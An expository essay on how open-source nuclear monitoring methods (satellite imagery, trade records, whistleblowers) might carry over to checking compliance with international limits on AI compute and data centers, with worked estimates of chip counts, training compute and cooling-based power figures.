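# Civilian nuclear monitoring as a model for civil-society verification of AI agreements

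## Civilian nuclear monitoring, AI agreements and the people who watch both

Civilian nuclear monitoring is the tracking of nuclear weapons programs by people outside government: university researchers, nonprofit staff, journalists and a few hobbyists. They buy satellite photographs, read budget documents and trade records, and study state television footage. They have found missile fields, counted warheads and shown that at least one alleged nuclear site was not nuclear. In the past few years, another group has begun similar work on artificial intelligence (AI), tracking the data centers, chips and companies behind the most capable systems. Some of them think the same methods could help check compliance with an international agreement limiting AI.

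### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting and interpreting evidence about an activity, whether or not an agreement governs it, while verification means using such evidence to judge whether a party is keeping to an agreement. A researcher who counts new missile silos in the Chinese desert is monitoring but not verifying, because no treaty limits how many silos China may build.

Most of the civilian groups practice open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, filings and news. Many of them call it OSINT, the intelligence agencies' abbreviation. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) points out that the agencies routinely do this work too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states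 keep their nuclear material to peaceful uses, also uses open-source analysis routinely. Outsiders can therefore contribute to a verification system without having a formal role in it.

Governments also have instruments that outsiders lack. These include national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismographs, which it can use without the other side's help. The first American photographic satellite, Corona, failed on 13 missions before one succeeded in 1960. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, according to political scientist Amy Zegart's 2019 Defense One article, *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*. For decades, almost nobody outside a few governments had pictures of that quality.

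The gap has since narrowed a good deal. Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that around 2010 most affordable commercial images had a resolution of about one meter. An analyst could spot an aircraft on a runway but not tell its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimeters or better.

### Bomb material and computing power

An atomic bomb needs fissile material that can sustain a nuclear explosion, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither exists in nature in a usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want about 90 percent. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about 1 percent heavier, so a plant has to separate the two by that small difference in mass. A single gas centrifuge separates very little, so engineers link thousands together and run them for months.

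The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium. The used fuel is dangerously radioactive, so a second plant dissolves it behind heavy shielding and extracts the plutonium chemically.

The finished material for a bomb weighs kilograms and would fit in a car. The plants that make it are far harder to hide, and they need specialists, equipment and years of construction. Civilian monitoring relies largely on this difference. Outsiders can rarely see the material, but they can often see signatures, the observable traces of an activity that help distinguish it from others.

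AI also depends on physical equipment. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both training and inference run on specialized chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, large buildings with their own heavy-duty power supply and cooling. AI compute is the processing capacity of such chips, or the amount of calculation done on them.

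Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The figure is the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. The 8-bit format stores numbers coarsely, but it is fast and AI work tolerates the lower precision well. If a newer chip does 2.5 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, then 10,000 of the newer chips count as 25,000 H100e. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two sites with the same H100e figure may not be equally good at training a large model.

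Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put worldwide deliveries of AI chips at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents by late 2025. The 13 large American sites then in Epoch's database held about 2.5 million, so even the best public catalog of the time did not show where most of the world's AI compute was.

### From Szilard to the satellite analysts

The idea that citizens should help police nuclear agreements is nearly as old as the bomb. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, set it out in a 1946 essay, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" It appeared in *One World or None*, a one-dollar book in which, according to TIME's *World War III Preview*, 17 scientists, generals and pundits explained what atomic war would mean.

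Szilard kept returning to the problem of inspection. In *On Disarmament* (Szilard, 1961), written for a meeting that year of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, he argued that inspection seemed hopeless because people imagined a foolproof treaty that would spell out every measure in detail. By then, supporters of citizen inspection were losing, because American fears of spying worked against any such scheme and governments were building surveillance aircraft and satellites that they kept to themselves.

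Joseph Rotblat, another Manhattan Project physicist and a co-founder of Pugwash, revived the idea in 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet Union. He called it societal verification, meaning that citizens and independent groups help check compliance with a treaty. Rotblat (1993) argued in *Societal Verification* that for other weapons, people generally accept checks that are 90 to 95 percent effective. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, though, a state that hid even a few could blackmail the rest, so the error had to be very nearly zero. He did not believe that instruments and inspectors alone would ever achieve this. Inspectors had just discovered that Iraq had run undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly outside the reach of routine IAEA inspections.

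Rotblat proposed two kinds of civilian monitoring. In the first, scientists, engineers and workers in the relevant plants and industries blow the whistle when they notice odd recruitment, unexplained purchases or a colleague who has suddenly stopped publishing. In the second, people outside the nuclear complex report what they can see of construction, transport and effects on their surroundings. Rotblat thought both suited nuclear weapons, because a secret program needs complex facilities and many people with rare skills, any of whom might talk. He also wanted treaties to make such reporting a legal right and duty, which no nuclear treaty has done.

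The civilian monitoring that developed later is related to this plan but differs from it. Rotblat defined societal verification as checking "by means other than technological verification", which excludes satellite images. He also had in mind citizens reporting on their own governments, whereas most of today's analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and focus much of their attention on North Korea, Iran and China. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian see only a family resemblance between the two.

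The practice began in print in 1984, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, started publishing the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* series. The first volume described American nuclear forces, two volumes in 1987 covered how and where the United States made its warheads, and later ones covered the Soviet Union and then Britain, France and China. In the early 1990s dealers in the United States and Russia began to sell images from spy satellites, and in 1995 the American government released its old Corona spy satellite photographs. John Pike used such commercial and declassified images to inform public debate about the world's arsenals through Public Eye, a program he built at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit group founded by Manhattan Project veterans. The Iraq war of 2003 spurred the field further, since the American and British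 governments had justified the war with claims about forbidden weapons that proved unfounded.

Zegart counted 17 major groups or players tracking illicit nuclear activity in 2019. Three groups come up constantly. At the Federation of American Scientists, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda count the weapons of every nuclear-armed state. Jeffrey Lewis leads a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California that specializes in working out where a photograph was taken and what it shows. David Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, best known for its work on Iran's enrichment plants.

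### How a case runs

A case usually begins with a tip, or when a government publicly raises concerns about a country. Analysts buy satellite images of the place, compare them with whatever else they can find, and publish their findings. News coverage follows, then questions from politicians and calls for an official investigation, which may start the process again.

The best-known recent example began when Kristensen came across a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise and matched its landscape to satellite images. This led him to a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers that nobody had publicly identified. China was building new types of silo there under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. According to Korda, who took part in the search, the domes kept out the desert weather and blocked the view from above. But they also made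 the sites easier to find, because very little else in the desert looks like a row of inflated domes. Within a month, in the summer of 2021, researchers had used the domes to find three more fields with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, soon confirmed the finds. The images showed where the silos were and how many China was building, but not how many would ever hold a missile.

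Sometimes the tip is false. In 2015, while governments were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, an Iranian opposition group announced that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. Lewis's team debunked the claim within a week. Maritan made identity cards and other secure documents. Satellite images showed no construction at the site in the relevant period, and none of the ventilation or electrical equipment that enrichment needs. A 3-D model showed that the space was too small. The group's photograph of a lead door, offered as proof of radioactive material inside, came from a commercial website. The team also traced a man who had visited the office, who said that foreign contractors regularly came and went there.

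Counting weapons is slower work, and no single picture reveals the total. In 2010 the Obama administration disclosed that the American stockpile held 5,113 warheads. Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris had estimated 5,100. Their estimate was impressively close, but the American stockpile is one of the easier ones to estimate because the United States publishes budgets and answers freedom-of-information requests. China and North Korea offer nothing comparable.

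### The AI monitors

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, runs the most detailed public effort to track large AI data centers. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub, opened in November 2025, combines satellite images with building permits and company statements to estimate how much power each large site can draw and how many H100 equivalents it holds. It publishes its methods and data, so others can check the results.

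The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also compares company announcements with satellite images of two sites, one at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and one that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The announcements and images did not always match. The report concludes that official timelines and permits are not enough by themselves, and proposes satellite imagery as one of several tools for checking future AI agreements. Korda helped publish the report, so the nuclear and AI communities overlap directly here. The researcher who wrote it had also worked on Epoch AI's hub and used its data, so agreement between the two projects is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

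SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, also uses satellite images to follow data centers, but it sells its model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. People who do not pay cannot inspect the reasoning. Two other organizations focus more on trade and policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has studied AI chip smuggling, and the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk follows Chinese technology policy, often using Chinese-language sources.

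### What there is to verify so far

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap chips or training.

After the leaders of the United States and China met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about SI incidents (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Chinese government announced the same two things but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explained that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the announcements differ less than they appear to. Still, the two governments have not agreed on a term for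 the subject and are some way from a text that anyone could verify. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new channels important.

On November 11 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen eight days later. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Outsiders would have almost no way to check such a promise, because no satellite can show whether an officer or a program picked a target. One outlet reported a broader agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no terms (BigGo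 Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

Britain has the most developed proposal. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 30, 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It has four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends. The expert checks would give outsiders a formal role, though one closer to an auditor's than to a satellite analyst's. None of the guardrails includes a quantity that anyone could measure from outside, such as a number of chips or an amount of training.

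The politics are also difficult. Stan reported in September that Trump rejects global AI rules (*'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, cites two more obstacles, a very tight timetable and internal disagreements. Britain is nonetheless putting the international effort ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

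For now, the people who track data centers have no limit to check anyone's compliance with. Nuclear analysts found China's silo fields without a treaty to enforce, but they were looking for objects that few people build and that serve one purpose. How much of what outsiders achieved in the nuclear field can be repeated for AI?

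## What an AI agreement would need checked, and which checks outsiders can make

Whether outsiders could verify an AI agreement depends on what the agreement would need checked and how sure its parties would want to be. Nuclear negotiators have argued over both questions for decades, and the terms they use apply fairly well to AI.

### Correctness and completeness

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declaration. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain. The IAEA (2013) holds that it has the right and the obligation to verify both. By checking correctness, inspectors can show that nobody has diverted declared material to a forbidden use. To check completeness, they have to show that there is no secret plant.

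Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors cannot count drums in a storeroom they don't know about. Until 1991 they concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The discovery of Iraq's secret program that year exposed the gap, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared sites. South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons voluntarily, had to show that its account of the old program left nothing out, so it gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere".

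*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI problem the same way. Someone has to verify that the declared uses of large amounts of AI compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centers.

### Three inspections or seven

Verification is adequate when the parties can accept the remaining risk that someone cheats undetected. Instruments cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, as American and Soviet negotiators found in 1963.

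The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while President Kennedy's government insisted on seven. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, called it "a complete impasse".

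Seven was itself a compromise. The United States had suggested 20 in 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. At a White House meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that there would be about 60 suspicious events a year and argued that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test.

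Suppose inspectors had picked among those 60 events at random and always recognized a test site when they reached one. If one event was a bomb test, three inspections would find it 5 percent of the time and seven about 12 percent. If ten were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 43 percent with three inspections and 74 percent with seven. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious places first and done better. Seven inspections are better than three, but we can't conclude from this arithmetic that seven are enough.

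The American position rested on the judgments that only a series of tests would matter militarily and that a series would be detected. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed because he thought the Soviets could spread a series over several locations without detection and learn something useful from it.

Wiesner looked for a way around the disagreement over how many inspections to allow. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He argued that three inspections anywhere plus two in the Kuriles alone would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere. But the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Khrushchev thought more than three amounted to spying, and in July he withdrew even his offer of three. The treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests.

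People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can also use technical doubts against it. *The politics of verification* (1993) argues that opponents of later nuclear test limits presented uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw, although the main obstacle was the reluctance of several American administrations. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, scored 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They also concluded that political conditions explained the outliers better than the danger of the weapons did. The scores depend on weights they chose themselves, but the gap between these two treaties is probably too wide to be a result of that choice.

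### Three possible AI rules

Proposals for AI agreements mostly come down to limiting or reporting large training runs, registering chips, or halting new large clusters.

A limit on training runs needs a compute threshold above which it applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build AI far more capable than people. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is strict enough to cover a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025,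 which the paper puts at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

An H100 chip can do roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second at its peak. At half that speed, 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 could in principle reach it in under three hours. An analyst who counts the chips at a large site can therefore learn that its owner could break the limit. To find out whether the owner has broken it, someone has to know what the chips were doing, for how long, and whether chips elsewhere were working on the same model. The limit also needs revising as better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

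*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a milder agreement than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold before it starts. Monitors would need the same information as for a ban, but sooner. Daley points out that if they learn of an undeclared run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

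In a chip register, owners declare how many AI chips they have and where they keep them. The register is correct if the chips are in the buildings listed, and complete if there are no other chips. Checking it means following chips from the factory through sales and shipping, then looking inside the buildings. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities, about $500,000 worth in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

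A halt on new large clusters is the easiest of these rules for outsiders to monitor, because satellites can photograph the construction. Owners could get around it by putting faster chips in existing buildings. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which would let them train one model across several smaller sites instead of in a large cluster.

### Who can make which check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, grouped by whether they require nothing from the suspected country, access to its sites, or rules about chip design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from three goals: locating AI compute, showing that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that test results belong to the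 right model. Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work.

Sorted by who could carry them out, the checks look like this:

| Check | Who can make it | What it can show |
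|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images, permits, filings, news | Outsiders alone | Large sites and their rough size |
| Trade and customs records | Outsiders where records are public; governments hold more | Where chips went |
| Tips from insiders | Outsiders can receive them; legal protection needs a state | Anything the insider knows |
| Private grid data, bank reports, intercepted messages, spies | Intelligence services and other agencies | Hidden sites and purchases |
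| Chip counts, cameras, staff interviews | Inspectors with access | Whether a register is correct |
| Power sensors and network taps | Inspectors with access and special equipment | Whether chips did the declared work |
| Location or activity reports from the chip | States and chipmakers, using secure hardware | Where chips are and what they do |

Wasil and colleagues count satellite images, customs data, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers as "national technical means", a broader use of the term than in arms control. Outsiders can use some of these methods. Wasil and colleagues cite Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group that used commercial satellite images to spot new tunneling at China's Lop Nur test site. But outsiders cannot see confidential bank reports or steal data from a power grid.

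The limit on training runs is hard to check without access to the data center. In the approach Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Verifiers rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At half speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 278,000 of them, or just under 4 percent. To rule out such a run, the verifiers would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's time, which analysts cannot come close to doing from satellite images.

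Most of the special hardware for checking an AI agreement is not ready. One proposal is to locate a chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do much of the same checking now by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in.

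Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their six layers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips and hidden sites may be hard to find. But the draft treaty lists open-source intelligence as one way to locate existing chips.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is more encouraging. Krawec examined three IAEA tools in detail and rated a public database of open-source material the most feasible for AI, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Krawec rated an official inventory of data center hardware the least feasible, because it needs an authority that can demand one. The ranking measures how easy each tool is to set up, though, and an inventory would reveal far more than a public database.

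Outsiders can help most with checking whether declarations are complete. They might find a large site that nobody has declared, but they can say very little about what the chips at a declared site did last month.

### The case for outside monitoring

The argument that outsiders would help an agreement has three premises:

1. They raise the chance that somebody detects cheating.
2. They give states without their own satellites evidence of their own.
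3. Governments can discuss public evidence without exposing secret sources.

The importance of detection comes out clearly in a model by Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state may secretly arm while another watches. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is what a cheating state stands to lose. S is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the arming succeeds (probability λ) and everybody sees the result, or because the other side detects arming that has not yet succeeded (probability τ). The right side is what the cheating state hopes to gain. W is the value of a conflict fought with the new arms, V is what the cheating state gets once the deal has collapsed, and k is the cost of arming.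 The factor δ discounts the future. If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the bracket from 0.28 to 0.37, so the expected loss from cheating grows by about a third, even with no inspections.

Outsiders may not raise τ by much, however. If an intelligence agency would catch a violation 60 percent of the time and outsiders, working independently, 20 percent, together they catch 68 percent. If the outsiders find only what the agency would have found anyway, the figure stays at 60 percent. The model also assumes no false alarms, though civilian analysts and intelligence agencies can both raise them. Still, outsiders look in places where a given agency has no reason to report violations. Epoch AI's first catalog covered American data centers, and American intelligence is unlikely to report violations there to Beijing.

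One objection to citing the benefit to states without satellites is that their opinions may not matter much. The draft treaty's executive council would begin with only the United States and China, which both have excellent satellites. But Daley notes that a real agreement would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services, and those countries would have to decide whether to believe an accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found institutional inspectors in 47 percent of multilateral cases in their treaty data, against 5 percent of bilateral ones. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Open evidence shares some of this advantage because a skeptical government can buy the image and examine it, but its neutrality is limited while most of the analysts work in the West.

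Of the three, publicity has the most mixed effects. It helps officials, who can point to a commercial photograph without revealing what a spy satellite can see. But the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations, and Mayhew and colleagues draw on that case to advise governments to raise concerns early and, where possible, in private, because public disputes make positions harder to change. Analysts could give a treaty's commission time to respond before they publish, but nobody could make them wait, and their independence is part of their value.

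The argument also assumes that detection comes early enough to allow a response. That seems reasonable for a halt on new clusters, since large data centers take many months to build. It is much less reasonable for a training run that could be over in days.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to convince the other side that it is complying, but the same information may help the other side attack it. Sometimes no level of access is enough to show compliance without also putting the state's security at risk.

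They find this in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had little left to hide, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, whose construction spies could follow without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

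By that reasoning, outside monitoring looks attractive because it requires no access. Daley is less sure that better technology solves the problem. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and supply chains, even a narrow report on compliance can reveal a lot. A state that fears this restricts what it shares, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Opponents at home then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which is more intrusive.

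Daley proposes designing monitoring channels that separate information about compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state audit what those channels collect. Nobody could impose these limits on independent analysts, who are free to combine public data however they like. A public map of data centers would be useful to both a treaty body and a foreign military planner. How much this matters for AI is still a guess, because no state has yet had to accept or refuse such monitoring under a treaty.

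The nuclear record suggests that states will sometimes give up a great deal of secrecy. Under the intermediate-range missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

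Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans. This is good evidence, but it covers only a handful of known attempts at serious cheating and excludes any violations that nobody discovered. The IAEA's earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The agency still depends partly on tips from national intelligence services to find them.

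Baker concluded that preparation could reduce the main foreseeable problems in verifying an AI agreement to ones that nuclear negotiators had managed. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and governments would have to start with a limited verification system that they could expand quickly. This conclusion concerns inspectors who have access to the chips, so it offers much less support for the idea that outsiders could verify an agreement on their own.

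## Physical signatures of nuclear plants and AI data centers

The best signatures come from something the activity can't do without. Reactors and AI chips, for example, both produce a great deal of heat that has to be removed, and the cooling equipment is large and mostly outdoors. Fences and trucks are weak signatures because so many sites have them.

Analysts looking at a site have to determine separately whether a facility is there, how big it is, and what it is doing. Images of a reactor under construction may show that it exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether its owners want electricity or plutonium. News stories about data centers often confuse size with activity by reporting the number of chips a building could hold as if that many were already running there.

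### Nuclear signatures

A working reactor gives off heat through cooling towers or as warm water piped into a river or the sea. Outsiders can often see the steam, or a patch of river that stays open when the rest freezes. Analysts watched the cooling tower at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor until the government blew it up in 2008, and afterwards they watched the river. Heat also helps analysts estimate how much plutonium a reactor makes. A reactor that burns natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so one that runs at 25 megawatts for 300 days makes nearly 7 kilograms, compared with about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

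Centrifuge plants are much harder to spot. A plant that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year draws something like 100 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets. It needs ventilation, a steady power supply and usually guards, but so do plenty of factories. Analysts have the best chance of identifying a plant during construction. Satellite photographs from 2002 showed the main halls of Iran's Natanz plant before builders covered them with concrete and earth. Missing equipment can also be good evidence against a claim, as it was when Lewis's team dismissed the one about Maritan's basement in Tehran.

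When a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, the fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap because it reacts with almost nothing. Sensitive instruments can detect it downwind, but commercial plants have released so much of it that a small secret plant may not stand out. Nuclear plants also shed microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. Unlike outsiders, inspectors can enter the building and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories then measure the isotopes in the particles to learn how enriched the uranium is.

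Civilian monitors do much better with nuclear tests, because an underground explosion sends seismic waves around the world and many seismograph stations publish their readings. Independent seismologists located all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017 and estimated their size.

| Signature | What it suggests | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Steam or warm water from a reactor | The reactor is running, and roughly how hard | Outsiders |
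| Ventilation and power supply at a large or buried hall | Possible enrichment | Outsiders, though other uses look similar |
| Krypton-85 in the air | Reprocessing of used fuel | Mainly governments and a few laboratories |
| Uranium or plutonium particles | What material workers have handled | Inspectors with access |
| Seismic waves | An underground test and its rough size | Outsiders |
| Cooling equipment outside a large building | A data center and its power capacity | Outsiders |
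| Rows of backup generators | Computers that must not lose power | Outsiders |
| A substation beside the building | A large electricity supply | Outsiders |
| Turning fans, water vapor, hot equipment | The data center is running, but not what it is computing | Outsiders with good images |

### Recognizing a data center

AI data centers need so much outdoor equipment because their chips sit very close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. One such rack draws about as much power as the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts, which large fans and air conditioners can cool.

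At ten times the density, air can't carry the heat away fast enough. Instead, liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to water, which carries it toward the outside. Some sites then use cooling towers, where part of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Others use air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow outdoor air across their coils.

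From above, a cooling tower looks like a block with a few large round fans on top, while an air-cooled chiller looks like a shipping container with many small ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines this equipment with two other features to tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories: a row of backup generators, usually diesel, along the side of the building, and a substation. In the United States, a substation looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, builders often put a roof over the substation, but the cables still come out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a big building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

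An analyst needs images with a resolution of about 50 centimeters to make out most of these features, and 30 centimeters or better to count the small fans on a chiller. Free 10-meter images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. Some data centers have none of the usual features.

The search for an AI data center usually starts with a tip, such as a news report, rather than a satellite image. Epoch AI's researchers read in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They looked through images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find data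 centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic. Nuclear analysts often need a tip too, but many more structures look like data centers than like missile silos.

In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. That is roughly three times the share it covered at its launch 13 months earlier. The interval is wide because it is hard to know how much compute exists in total. The database leaves out many sites below 100 megawatts.

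### From fans to megawatts

Once they have found a data center, Epoch AI's researchers estimate its size mainly from the cooling. They collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on things visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures the fans. The model converts this into the heat that one unit can remove, and then:

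IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical power used by the computing equipment alone. The formula divides by an overhead because power supplies and lights also produce heat that the cooling has to remove. For the whole site, including the power that the cooling itself uses, the formula is:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

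Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI's "peak" PUE compares the two at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information.

For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is within 1 percent of the figure derived from a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates about 15 MW per fan, or 210.5 MW in total. The permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW.

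This is an impressive match, but it confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. Cooling overhead should not exceed the peak PUE, so at Google's usual peak PUE of 1.2, the towers would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the directory entry for the site, lists about 79 MW per building. Google may have installed much more cooling than its computers need, or Epoch AI may have given more weight to other evidence. An analyst could therefore measure these towers perfectly and still estimate more than twice the IT power listed in the directory.

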